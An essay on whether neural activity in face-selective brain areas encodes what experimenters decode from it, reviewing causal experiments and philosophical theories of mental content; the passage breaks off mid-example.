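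How success is tested matters as much. In another illustration by Kamitani and Shirakawa, 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, which do not depend on brain activity. Λ is then 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so realism is almost worthless as evidence. If the test is instead to identify the correct picture among 100 candidates from the reconstruction, a genuine one might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, so Λ is 90. The candidates have to be similar to the target, because otherwise its category alone would be enough to identify it.

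Researchers also have to judge how well a reconstruction matches the original by features that the system did not use to make the reconstruction. In a reanalysis of a published study on imagined pictures, Shirakawa, Kamitani and their colleagues built reconstructions from decoded CLIP features alone. When judged by CLIP features, the reconstructions were closer to the correct picture than to another one about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison, the result was close to chance. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the reanalysis comes from their own group and has not yet been peer reviewed.

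## Whether the brain uses the information an experimenter finds

If a reconstruction works with real brain data and fails with shuffled data, the activity contains information about what the person saw, but this doesn't show whether any later part of the brain uses it. Romain Brette, a neuroscientist at the Institut de la Vision in Paris, raises a more basic objection in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018). He argues that neuroscientists who say a neuron "encodes" a stimulus are describing a relationship that only the experimenter can observe, not the brain. The journal published 27 commentaries on his article, many of them hostile.

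### Brette's argument

Brette also sets out his case in a blog post, *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"*. In premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. "This neuron codes for orientation" means that its firing rate varied with orientation in a particular experiment.
2. To infer the orientation from a firing rate, experimenters look it up on the tuning curve. They could draw the curve only because they chose the stimuli.
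3. The inference also relies on facts that the firing rate doesn't carry, such as the contrast, or that the stimulus was a bar at all.
4. The animal has no tuning curve and doesn't know the conditions of the experiment. It has only the spikes, and a great many stimuli can produce the same number of them.
5. So the experimenter can read the code, but it doesn't follow that the brain can.

The idealised neuron A illustrates the third premise. It fires at 20 spikes per second both to vertical stripes at half contrast and to stripes tilted 45° at full contrast.

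Brette also argues that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its signals stand for. Explaining perception by a code therefore seems to require a small reader inside the head, whose own perception then needs explaining. He also thinks a spike is more like an action than a message for someone to read, because it changes other cells at a particular moment, in a network full of loops.

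His reply to the commentaries, *Neural coding* (2019), includes an example of what can go wrong. Many mammals locate high-pitched sounds by comparing their loudness at the two ears. In the lateral superior olive, a structure in the brainstem, researchers found neurons whose firing rates varied steadily with the difference in loudness. For decades, the accepted view was that these neurons encode the difference and pass it on. In 2018, Franken and colleagues found that the neurons with this firing pattern were interneurons, which experimenters had recorded from by mistake. The experimenters had missed the principal neurons, which send signals to other areas and fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side.

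### What the commentators replied

Some commentators defended a modest sense of "code". Schultz and Gava proposed that a neural code is just the set of rules by which events in the world map onto neural activity. Brette replied that the heart's pacemaker cells fire faster when a person runs, so by that definition they encode running speed. De-Wit and colleagues agreed that researchers too often study what they themselves can decode, and said they should instead ask what the brain can decode. Brette also objected to this, because the brain doesn't turn its activity back into orientations or loudness differences.

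In *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, Barack and Jaegle (2019) dispute Brette's claim that only a whole organism has functions, so encoding and decoding can't be functions of its parts. They point out that biologists say the heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, although both serve the goals of the whole animal. They add that chains of simple causes can approximate a system with loops. Brette replies with the example of three gears, each meshed with the other two. Any pair would turn on its own, but the three together are stuck, and studying the pairs won't reveal why.

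Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, agreed with Brette that it would be a mistake to describe the brain as using a code that needs a reader, but thought most researchers already knew this. In his view, they already think of the brain as a causal system, and computation needs no one inside to interpret it.

Harnad's point also shows why the conclusion doesn't follow from the fourth premise. A later neuron can respond usefully without access to a tuning curve, because evolution and learning can adjust its connections. It also doesn't have to rely on one ambiguous cell, since neurons A and B together separate tilt from contrast. Brette replies that a list of firing rates is no more structured than a single rate, and that it is the observer who notices how the rates are related. But later cells could respond to that relationship, and experiments can test whether they do.

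The part of Brette's argument that survives is his demand for evidence about the effects of neural activity. He made the same demand in *Philosophy of the Spike* (2015), where he argued that researchers should ask which aspect of firing has a causal role, instead of which aspect varies with the stimulus. He does accept that animals represent things. For example, a cat can hear a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second and then turn its eyes to where the sound came from. Brette is willing to call this representation, because the cat's behaviour depends on the location of something it can no longer hear. But he denies that the behaviour shows that any particular neurons encode the location.

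### Separating the recorded neurons from the rest

Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, put the problem in statistical terms. Researchers want to know whether a stimulus *s* affects behaviour *b* by way of the recorded activity *r*. If *r* were the only route from one to the other, recordings would be enough, and the effect of the activity on behaviour would be

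effect of *r* on *b* = cov(*s*, *b*) / cov(*s*, *r*)

where cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities vary together. Suppose that each step up in a picture's contrast adds 10 spikes per second to a neuron's firing rate and 20 percentage points to the probability that a monkey reports a face. The formula then credits each extra spike per second with 2 percentage points. But if the picture affected the monkey's reports entirely through other neurons, which nobody recorded, the data would look the same and the true effect of this neuron would be zero. Researchers nearly always record a tiny fraction of the neurons involved.

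Jones and Kording name four conditions that together make it believable that neural activity has a causal role in a behaviour. The activity should correlate with the stimulus and the behaviour, inactivating the neurons should abolish the behaviour, activating them should produce it, and no parallel pathway should carry the same activity. They call experiments of this kind beautiful and rare, and think most are not feasible in mammals. Experiments on the face patches have come unusually close to meeting the first three conditions.

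### Activity that predicts choices

When a monkey sees the same faint picture many times, it sometimes reports a face and sometimes doesn't. If a neuron tends to fire more before the monkey reports a face, its activity predicts the choice even though the stimulus is the same. This is called a choice correlation.

A neuron's activity can carry information about the stimulus and also correlate with the animal's choices, even if the two are unrelated. Panzeri and colleagues (2017) therefore look for stimulus information that the animal's choices follow, including when it indicates the wrong stimulus. In an invented example, a monkey sees a face 100 times and makes 20 errors. A decoder applied to some of its neurons indicates a face on 80 trials and no face on the other 20. The information meets the criterion if the monkey's errors tend to fall on the 20 trials where the decoder is also wrong.

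| | Errors when the activity indicates a face (80 trials) | Errors when it indicates no face (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices follow this activity | 5 | 15 |
| Choices are unrelated to it | 16 | 4 |

In both rows, the decoder and the monkey are each right 80% of the time. Only the first row suggests that the monkey's judgement is related to the activity of these neurons.

Even the first row has several possible explanations. The neurons may drive the choice, or their firing may rise and fall with that of other neurons that do. The decision may also form elsewhere, with signals then sent back to these neurons. Katz and colleagues investigated this in monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots (abstract quoted in Bownds, 2016). Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) seemed to accumulate evidence as a decision formed, and their firing correlated strongly with the monkeys'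 choices. The correlations were weak in MT, the area specialised for motion. But when the researchers inactivated each area with a drug, the effect on the monkeys' judgements was larger for MT than for LIP, the reverse of the order suggested by the correlations.

### What people and monkeys lose

Brain damage gave researchers their first causal evidence about face processing. *Cortical face processing systems* (Yovel, Duchaine and Freiwald, 2024) describes Faith, who had surgery at 47 to remove a tumour from her right temporal lobe. Six days later, she mistook a visiting childhood friend for a doctor until the friend spoke. Faith could see her friend's long eyelashes and straight teeth but couldn't take in her whole face. She also could no longer judge age, sex or expression from faces, although she could still recognise voices. The damage included face-selective areas towards the back of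 the right hemisphere.

Two other patients make it unlikely that cases like this occur only because faces are harder to recognise than other things. R.M. couldn't recognise his own face in the mirror, but he beat every control participant at naming the make, model and year of cars in 210 photographs. C.K. struggled to tell a car from a chair but recognised upright faces about as well as other people do. If difficulty were the whole explanation, nobody would lose the ability to recognise objects while keeping the ability to recognise faces.

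Injuries are large, and experimenters can't control where they occur. They can also cut fibres that pass through the damaged area, so the deficit may come from other areas that have lost their input. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which briefly disrupts activity under a magnetic coil held against the head, allows a more controlled comparison. Yovel and colleagues describe experiments by Pitcher and colleagues on three neighbouring areas near the back of the brain. Disrupting the face-selective area made people worse at telling apart faces, but not bodies or objects. Disrupting the body-selective area impaired only judgements of bodies, and disrupting the third area, which is involved in object recognition, impaired only judgements of objects.

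All three areas respond substantially to the categories they did not seem to be needed for, which is direct evidence against the decoder's dictum. Haxby and colleagues could identify objects from voxels that respond most to faces, but the TMS results suggest that people can judge an object without a face area's response to it. These results don't prove that the response is useless, since other areas may make up for its loss, or the tests may have been too easy to reveal a small effect.

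In monkeys, researchers can silence a face patch itself. Sadagopan and colleagues (2017), in *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, injected muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, into the ML patch on one side of the brain and used imaging to check where it spread. When the monkeys searched cluttered scenes for a target, they were worse at finding faces, as if the faces had less contrast, but no worse at finding bodies or shoes. Injections that missed the patch served as a control. Any effect is notable because the monkeys could move their eyes freely and 11 of their 12 face patches still worked.

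Afraz and colleagues (2015) silenced neurons in monkeys with muscimol and, separately, with optogenetics, in which researchers make neurons sensitive to light so that light can switch them off. Silencing clusters of face-selective cells, probably near ML, made the monkeys slightly worse at judging whether a face was male or female, but silencing cells outside the clusters did not. The weak effect could mean that these cells contribute little, or that many others carry the same information.

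Removing a part of a system and seeing which function is lost doesn't reveal what the part did. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) illustrate this in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* with an old riddle: if removing a transistor from a radio makes the sound noisier, is it the transistor's job to reduce noise? They also warn that a causal conclusion covers only what the experimenter controlled. If silencing area A changes both area B and the animal's behaviour, the silencing caused both changes, but B may not have contributed to the change in behaviour.

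### Adding activity to face patches

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, trained two macaques to judge whether noisy pictures showed a face or something else. On some trials they passed a weak current through an electrode to activate a small cluster of neurons. This made the monkeys report a face more often when the cluster was face-selective, but not when it wasn't.

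A monkey might change its answer because it notices the stimulation itself, perhaps as a flash of light. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (2015), a review of such experiments, treats this as a serious possibility because monkeys can learn to report stimulation of the visual cortex when researchers reward them for it. In the 2006 experiment, stimulation had no effect at some sites, which is evidence against this explanation. If any odd sensation made the monkeys choose "face", stimulation should have had that effect at every site.

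People can describe how brain stimulation changes what they see. Parvizi and colleagues (2012), whose work Yovel and colleagues review, identified face-selective sites on the underside of one patient's right temporal lobe, then stimulated them. Faces looked grossly distorted to him, while other objects changed only subtly. A later study from the same group found that only stimulation on the right distorted faces. The left hemisphere also has face-selective areas, but stimulation there produced simple effects such as spots of light.

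Schalk and colleagues (2017) had a patient look at objects such as a box while they stimulated face-selective sites. He reported seeing an illusory face on top of whatever he was looking at, but the object did not seem to change. Stimulating nearby sites that responded to colour made him see rainbows instead. Schalk and colleagues concluded that information researchers can decode from an area may play no part in perception.

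Such reports come from very few people, and the stimulation is crude. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, Schrouff and colleagues (2020) applied current to the brains of seven patients for one to three seconds at a time while the patient looked at a person by the bed, their own reflection, or a cartoon face. They also ran sham trials with no current, which help to show whether a patient is reporting what they expect to see.

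Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, tested macaques with a wider range of pictures. The monkeys reported whether two pictures showed the same thing or different things. If stimulation distorts one of two identical faces, the monkey should wrongly report a difference. Stimulation strongly affected judgements of faces when the electrode was at the centre of a face patch. It did not affect judgements of many other objects, but it did affect judgements of apples, whose shape is compatible with a face, and of cartoon houses. It even affected judgements of some objects that did not activate the stimulated patch.

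A patch that is silent when a monkey looks at an object is unlikely to contribute to how the monkey normally sees that object. Stimulation forced the patch to send signals it would not otherwise have sent, and later areas responded to them. The experiment therefore shows what activity in the patch can do to perception, which goes beyond what it ordinarily does. Moeller and colleagues concluded that the face patches represent facial identity, and that activity there can also affect how monkeys see objects represented in other parts of the inferotemporal cortex.

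Stimulating other brain areas has given less clear results. In *It is not just the category* (2022), stimulating a patch of the macaque brain that responds most to bodies affected the monkeys' judgements of inanimate objects as well as bodies. The effect also depended on where on the screen the monkey had to look to answer. In the one monkey tested with the electrode in different positions, moving it by millimetres changed the effect.

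### Why a changed percept does not reveal the content

All these interventions show that face patches are causally involved in how monkeys and people see faces, but several accounts of what the activity means predict the same results. If the neurons that Afraz, Kiani and Esteky stimulated signal "face", extra firing should make a monkey report a face. The same should happen if they signal only "something round with dark patches near the top", because in a noisy picture that is good evidence for a face, and neither of the monkey's two possible answers was "round thing with dark patches".

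The results with apples don't show whether the patch represents faces or a kind of rounded shape. If it represents faces, stimulation may make the monkey mistakenly see something face-like in the apple. If it represents a rounded shape, stimulation may simply change how round the apple looks. Human patients can give more detailed reports, but a person who sees a face on a box is describing the result of everything the brain did after the stimulation. The stimulated cells might have supplied only part of the face, and later areas might have completed it.

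Another difficulty is that an electrode doesn't reproduce a natural pattern of activity. The natural patterns during a task fill only part of the space of possible firing rates, a part Jazayeri and Afraz call the intrinsic manifold. An intervention can move the activity to another point on the manifold or off it.

Neurons A and B show the difference. Vertical stripes at half contrast make A fire at 20 spikes per second and B at 0. If an experimenter adds 20 to B alone, both fire at 20, as they would for stripes tilted by 45° at full contrast. If later cells read the code as expected, the animal should report that tilt. Adding 20 to both neurons instead gives 40 and 20. These rates sum to 60, which would require a contrast of 150%, so no stripes could produce this pattern. What the animal then sees might reveal little about the code. Even the first intervention might produce an unnatural pattern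 across a larger set of neurons, because a third neuron that usually fires with B would stay silent.

Current from an electrode spreads to many cells, whatever their preferred axes. In patients, the stimulation also lasts a second or more, while face patches switch codes within a fifth of a second. Light offers finer control. Marshel and colleagues (2019) trained mice to discriminate between two orientations of stripes, then activated V1 neurons that preferred one of them, using holograms to focus light on many chosen cells at once. The mice responded as they would to stripes of that orientation. This is stronger evidence that the brain uses the orientation code than any electrode could give, because the experimenters chose the neurons by their tuning and the tuning correctly predicted the behaviour. To do the same experiment on face cells, experimenters would need a list of rival features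 by which to choose the neurons, and stimulation patterns that should produce different responses depending on which feature the brain uses.

### Tuning that drifts

A neuron's tuning often changes even when the animal's behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. We wouldn't expect this if the brain read the neuron's firing in a fixed way. In 2017 Driscoll and colleagues followed the same neurons in the parietal cortex of mice for weeks while the mice ran through a familiar virtual maze. Many neurons stopped firing at their usual point in the task or began to fire at another, yet the mice performed as well as before.

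One proposal is that the drift mostly happens in ways that don't affect the read-out. In an invented example, a later cell adds the firing rates of two neurons and signals a face when the total is above 30.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, first day | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| House, first day | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Face, a month later | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| House, a month later | 10 | 10 | 20 |

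The first neuron has lost its preference for faces and the second has gained one, but the later cell works as before. An experimenter who recorded only the first neuron would conclude that the code had vanished. With thousands of neurons, a great many such changes leave the total unchanged. But undirected drift would eventually alter the total.

Another proposal is that the read-out changes too. If the drift is slow, a later area could keep adjusting its connections, guided by errors in behaviour or by the neurons that have not yet changed. A third is that the relationships between patterns last longer than the patterns themselves, so two similar faces still produce activity similar to each other, even when different neurons are involved. Later areas would still have to learn which pattern now goes with which face. Some apparent drift may also come from changes in an animal's posture or attention,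 or in which cells the instrument picks up.

Brette raised a version of this problem for sensory neurons, many of which fire less as a stimulus continues. This adaptation lets the neurons transmit more information, as researchers often say, only if whatever reads the signals has information about how the code has changed. Brette asks how the rest of the brain could get that information without separate access to the stimulus. The tuning of V1 cells also changes with the task an animal is doing. Gilbert and Li suggested that higher areas can interpret the changed signals correctly because those areas initiated the change. That might work for a change of task, but higher areas don't initiate drift. The proposals above might answer Brette's question, but so far they are easier to demonstrate in models than in brains.

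### A chip as a test of the methods

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip that ran games such as *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders* (*How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners*, Pocket). They simulated the chip so that they could record from every transistor and remove any of them. They treated three games as the chip's behaviours.

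Some transistors seemed to have tuning curves for the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although representing brightness is not their function. When Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time, some removals stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other games. Those transistors perform elementary operations, such as part of an addition, that the game happened to need, but a neuroscientist might have concluded that they were specific to *Donkey Kong*. The methods found real structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

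Critics can fairly say that a chip is a poor model of a brain. Removing one transistor can stop a processor, but a brain can lose single neurons without noticeable harm, and researchers usually silence whole groups. Engineers also design processors so that the same circuits can run any program. Brette cites Tony Bell's argument that a computer's physical workings are designed not to interfere with its logic, and that the brain has no such division. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer and colleagues (2017) instead doubt that anyone can infer the processes behind behaviour by examining the processor, and they want researchers to analyse the behaviour first.

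Specialised brain areas probably make lesions more informative in a brain than in a chip. But however little a chip resembles a brain, the chip result still undermines the inference that a part is for a behaviour because removing it abolishes only that behaviour. The *Donkey Kong* transistors would no longer merit that name if a fourth game turned out to need them too. The face patches' specificity to faces has held up in tests with bodies, shoes and many other objects, but tests with apples and cartoon houses have shown that their influence extends beyond faces.

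## What would settle the meaning of a neural state

Suppose a monkey looks at an electrical socket, a white plate with two dark slots above a round hole. A face cell in its ML patch fires strongly, as some face cells do in response to such objects. The firing is a mistake if it means that a face is there, but correct if it means that there are dark spots on a light background. Recording from the cell or stimulating it would give the same results either way. We need a theory of content, an account of what makes a state about one thing and not another, to choose between these meanings.

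The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The representation is a state of the person's brain, its target is the paper, and its content is a cat. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between target and content. In the monkey's case, the representation is the cell's firing and the target is the socket, but the content is in dispute.

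### Why correlation and use leave the question open

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it. This makes error impossible. If a socket makes the cell fire, sockets are among the causes of its firing, so the firing means "face or socket" and is correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The theory also fails when the object is absent. If an experimenter asks a patient to imagine a saxophone and the patient does, the request helps cause the firing, but the firing isn't about the request.

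Correlation, which many neuroscientists rely on instead, doesn't help settle what a neural state means. In an invented example, a face cell fires strongly 100 times in a day: 90 times to faces, 6 to electrical sockets and 4 to other things with dark spots on a light background.

| Candidate content | Times the firing is correct | Firing at a socket |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 90 | Error |
| Face or socket | 96 | Correct |
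| Dark spots on a light ground | 100 | Correct |

If the strongest correlation determined the content, the cell would represent dark spots and would never be wrong. The problem is general, because "*A* or *B*" is always at least as probable as *A* alone. Correlation also can't distinguish between properties that always occur together. *Locating representations in the brain*, the introduction to a collection of papers by philosophers and neuroscientists, gives the standard example. The animals with hearts are the same animals as those with kidneys, but a thought about having a heart isn't a thought about having a kidney.

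Showing that the brain uses the firing of face cells doesn't settle what the firing represents, since stimulating the cells could have the same effect whether they signal faces or dark patches. Shea notes in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that researchers can disagree about what a state represents even when they agree on what the animal responds to and how it behaves.

Philosophers have proposed several further conditions that might determine content. Most developed their theories using the examples of frogs, toads and bacteria, so the conclusions below about the socket are inferences from those cases.

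### Information with a function

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from a strict kind of correlation, which he called indication. A state *R* indicates a condition *C* if, given normal background conditions, the probability of *C* when *R* occurs is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia repeats his doorbell example. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only visitors ring doorbells, but not if squirrels start to ring them too.

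Indication can't be wrong, so Dretske added the idea of function to explain how a state can misrepresent. A state represents what evolution or learning recruited it to indicate, and it can fail to indicate that later or in new surroundings. If face cells acquired their function in a world without electrical sockets, they make an error when they fire at one.

Dretske saw a problem with this, which he illustrated with ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with magnetic north, which guides them down to sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. This is an error if the function of the tiny magnets is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution seems to have selected for both, since the magnets indicate low oxygen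 by indicating magnetic north. Similarly, a face cell may indicate faces by indicating dark spots.

Dretske answered that a state has determinate content only if the animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing. If a monkey can learn to detect a face from a hat, a voice or a way of walking, there is no fixed list of signs for the state to indicate, and only the face remains constant. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is finite. The requirement also seems to rule out errors in innate perception, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content.

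The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that the perfect correlation Dretske needed would occur often enough during recruitment. In his own theory, a state means the cause that its other causes depend on. *Locating representations in the brain* illustrates this with a hiker who mistakes a harmless water snake for a venomous copperhead. Water snakes cause the thought "copperhead" only because copperheads do, whereas copperheads would cause it even if water snakes didn't. For the face cell, this theory seems to favour dark spots. Faces and sockets may both drive the cell because of their dark spots, and if so, a cell that stopped responding to the spots would stop responding to both.

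### What evolution selected the state to do

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed theories of content based on biological function. They began with the fact that something can have a function it fails to perform. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so a diseased heart still has this function even when it can't pump. If a neural state's content depends on its function, the state can likewise have content that doesn't match what is in front of the animal.

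In Millikan's theory, a representation's content is the condition that had to hold in the past for its consumers, the systems that use it, to perform their functions. Later areas of a monkey's brain presumably used the signals of face cells to recognise companions or to tell where they were looking, and this worked only when a face was present. The signals therefore mean that a face is present, and the firing at the socket is an error.

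Neander focused more on what the sensory system has the function of responding to. According to *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026), Neander holds that a toad's visual system represents a moving, wormlike stimulus, whether or not it is food. By analogy, a face cell represents a facelike look, so its firing at the socket is correct because the socket has that look. Error is still possible, for example if an electric current makes the cell fire while the monkey looks at a blank wall.

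Fodor objected in 1990 that if all the small black things a frog's ancestors caught were flies, natural selection could not have favoured detecting flies over detecting small black things. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve this kind of problem. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and black. Similarly, monkeys presumably benefited from recognising other monkeys, not from noticing dark spots.

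This reply answers Fodor but doesn't decide between Millikan and Neander. Neander can accept that the benefit came from faces and still hold that the visual system produced that benefit by responding to a certain appearance.

Another objection involves an exact physical copy of a macaque that comes into existence by chance. Its face cells would fire exactly as the original's do, but they would have no evolutionary history, and so no functions and no content. Many people find this hard to believe. It is less strange on Shea's account, where functions can come from learning and from helping an organism persist, as well as from natural selection, so the copy's cells would begin to acquire content as it lived.

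### Maps inside the head

A road map represents a region by having a similar structure. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, sets out an influential analysis of such representations by Paweł Gładziejewski, which has four conditions:

1. The representation has a structure similar to that of its target.
2. The similarity guides what the system does about the target.
3. It can do so when the system is not in contact with the target.
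4. The system can detect errors that the representation leads to.

The first condition requires each part of the representation to correspond to one part of the target, and a relation between parts of the representation to match a relation between parts of the target. On the map, one dot is to the left of another when the town it stands for is west of the other town.

This theory applies to the pattern of activity across the whole patch, because a single face cell isn't a map. Suppose pictures that look alike produce similar patterns, and the socket's pattern lies among those for faces. If the patch is a map of faces, it misrepresents the socket by placing it among them, but if it is a map of visual shapes in general, it may correctly place the socket near things that look like it.

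Structure alone can't settle which of these the patch is, because similar structures are too easy to find. Three patterns in a row could stand for three faces in order of width, or equally for three sockets in order of size. The usual answer is that only a similarity the animal uses counts. An animal that relies on a map should do better when the map matches more closely and worse when it is distorted, which experimenters could test. But then use largely determines content, as it does in Millikan's theory.

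Facchin argues that nobody has observed a structural representation in the brain, whether in single neurons, in the maps laid out across the cortex or in spaces of population activity. A candidate fails if one of its parts stands for several things, as when a cell responds equally to two different faces. The relation that carries the information also has to be the same throughout the map, so a face patch that changes its code after about 100 milliseconds would have to count as two maps, one after the other. Shea is more optimistic about the rat hippocampus. He thinks the relations between place cells represent relations between places because the rat uses those relations between cells to find its way.

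### Shea's account by task function

Shea combines several of these ideas. He calls an outcome a task function if a system brings it about reliably from different starting points and despite disturbances. Something must also explain why the system does this, such as natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival. An internal state gets its content from the correlation or structural similarity that most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome.

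His main example is a simplified frog in which a cell's firing makes the tongue dart towards one location. The task function is to catch a fly there. The table shows how he treats several candidate contents, and its last column gives an equivalent for the face cell.

| Candidate for the frog | Shea's verdict | Equivalent for the face cell |
|---|---|---|
| Small black thing | Excluded: being small and black doesn't help the frog survive | Dark spots on a light ground |
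| Something that promotes fitness | Excluded: restates the success without explaining it | Something useful to notice |
| Pattern of light on the retina | Excluded: helps only because it goes with a fly | Facelike pattern on the retina |
| One of three particular species of fly | Excluded: an arbitrary list is a poor causal explanation | Face of one of three particular monkeys |
| Fly, or flying nutritious object | Both remain | Face, or head of an animal |

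Shea accepts that the frog's content is indeterminate between the last two candidates, and calls it "flyish". He doesn't require the frog to be able to distinguish flies from pellets. A stronger correlation doesn't automatically determine content either, so the face cell can represent faces even if its firing correlates better with dark spots. On this account, the cell's firing at the socket is an error.

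This verdict depends on the cell's task function. The silencing experiment by Sadagopan and colleagues is evidence that finding faces is one function of the ML patch. But it doesn't show how the patch came to have this role, which matters on Shea's account. His example is the system animals use to estimate how many things they see. In an animal that has learned to choose the larger collection for many kinds of things, the system's states represent number. If the same mechanism evolved in a simpler animal only for following the larger shoal of fish, its content could be more specific.

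The same might happen with face cells. If experimenters rewarded a monkey for pressing a lever whenever it saw dark spots on a light background, and its face cells came to control the response, the cells might acquire a second task function. Their firing at the socket would then be correct in that task.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies* (2019), Shea reports two objections from Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science. She thinks his account contains a pragmatic element he hasn't recognised, and that it makes content unnecessary for explanation. The first objection has some support. Shea prefers "fly" to "object worth eating" partly because it explains more clearly how the frog's different mechanisms catch different prey, and what counts as clear may depend on the reader. But he excludes the pattern on the retina because of the order of causes, which doesn't depend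 on anyone's interests. The verdict on the socket needs only this second kind of reason.

### Content as a gloss

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan says that neuroscientists can explain what a brain does without saying what its states are about. On her view, a complete explanation describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes, how neurons carry out the computation, and which things in the animal's normal surroundings correlate with its internal states. Saying that a state represents a face adds a gloss, an informal description that connects the mechanism with the ability scientists wanted to explain.

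For the face cell, the explanation would be that it adds up weighted visual features, the total is usually high when a face is present, and later areas respond to that total. This would account for both how the monkey finds faces and why a socket makes the cell fire.

On Egan's view, the firing is correct or mistaken only relative to a gloss. The frog's state can mean "fly" to someone explaining the frog's place in its environment, "food" to someone explaining its survival, and "small dark moving thing" to someone explaining how the mechanism works. Likewise, a biologist studying how monkeys find companions can call the firing at the socket a mistake while a physiologist studying what drives the cell calls it correct, and neither has overlooked a fact that would prove the other right.

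Orlandi finds this unconvincing, because not knowing exactly what the toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. Some attributions of content are also better than others, given how the mechanism works and where the animal lives. Orlandi compares the toad's neurons to a barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on what it measures in a given setting.

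In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander (2015) doubts that a view like Egan's is stable. She thinks it ends up as dualism, a denial that content exists, or the naturalism it was meant to replace. One difficulty is explaining how the scientists' own thoughts get their content. A gloss depends on people who think about faces, and Egan extends her account to ordinary beliefs. If those people's thoughts have content only relative to another gloss, there is a regress. Otherwise, some brain states have content independently of anyone's description, and we still need to know how.

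### Heemskerk's case study

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends content with Chang and Tsao's study of face cells. He reconstructs Egan's argument roughly as follows:

1. Content explains an ability only if it is part of the scientific theory and not just a gloss.
2. To be part of the theory, content must help scientists to distinguish one kind of state from another, and a natural relation must determine it.
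3. Scientists distinguish states by the mathematical functions they compute, and convenience influences which contents they assign.
4. So content doesn't explain the ability.

Heemskerk accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. Chang and Tsao found that cells in the middle patches mostly responded to the shape of a face, while cells in AM mostly responded to its appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. Both kinds of cell compute a weighted sum of a face's features. In a simplified case, a shape cell might double a number for the width of the face, and an appearance cell might double a number for complexion. The arithmetic is the same, so the cells differ in what the number stands for. Location doesn't distinguish them either, because Chang and Tsao found some cells of each kind in both places.

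Egan could reply that cells with different weights compute different functions. Heemskerk anticipates this and says that mathematics alone doesn't explain why a cell has its weights. The weights describe how the cell responds to features of faces, and without those features they would explain nothing about face recognition. But Egan's kind of explanation already includes correlations between cells and features of the world, so Heemskerk has to show that content is more than such a correlation.

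He proposes that the brain itself narrows down the possible contents, because a state can represent only differences that earlier stages can detect and later stages can decode. Suppose a neuron fires at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, but later neurons respond to any higher rate as they would to 50. An experimenter could distinguish the two colours from the neuron's firing, but the rest of the brain could not, so the difference isn't part of the content.

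This restriction is useful, and it leads Heemskerk to conclude that face cells do not represent faces. Chang and Tsao gave "shape" an exact technical definition, and each cell responded on average to about six of their 50 dimensions. They never defined "face" this way, so Heemskerk, like Egan, regards "face" as a gloss. If so, the firing at the socket isn't a mistake about a face. It is unclear whether the firing is correct about shape, because Chang and Tsao's dimensions come from landmarks on human faces, and a socket lacks some of these, such as a hairline.

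The case study has two weaknesses. First, Chang and Tsao showed what researchers could decode, but Heemskerk admits that further tests are needed to show whether the brain decodes the same information. Second, the axes Chang and Tsao measured probably blended two codes, as later work on the switch by Shi and colleagues suggests. The case study may still show how content could belong to a theory, even if this theory gets some of the contents wrong.

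Much of the disagreement is about whether a brain must be able to distinguish what it represents from things that look the same. Heemskerk and Neander set some requirement of this kind, while Shea does not. If the requirement were very strict, vision could represent only something that looks like an apple, never an apple itself, so no one could mistake a wax apple for a real one by sight. A very loose requirement would allow a cell to represent differences that have no effect on anything in the brain.

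### Several contents at once

In *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, Hacohen and Vishne argue from population codes that content depends partly on researchers. Their main example is an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013), in which two macaques watched clouds of red and green dots, some of which moved together to the left or right. A cue showed whether the monkey had to report the main colour or the direction of motion. Most of the recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex had mixed selectivity, but the population as a whole carried separate information about colour and motion in the same trials.

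A simple version has two neurons, with *X* for motion and *Y* for colour:

*n*₁ = ½*X* + ½*Y*

*n*₂ = ½*X* − ½*Y*

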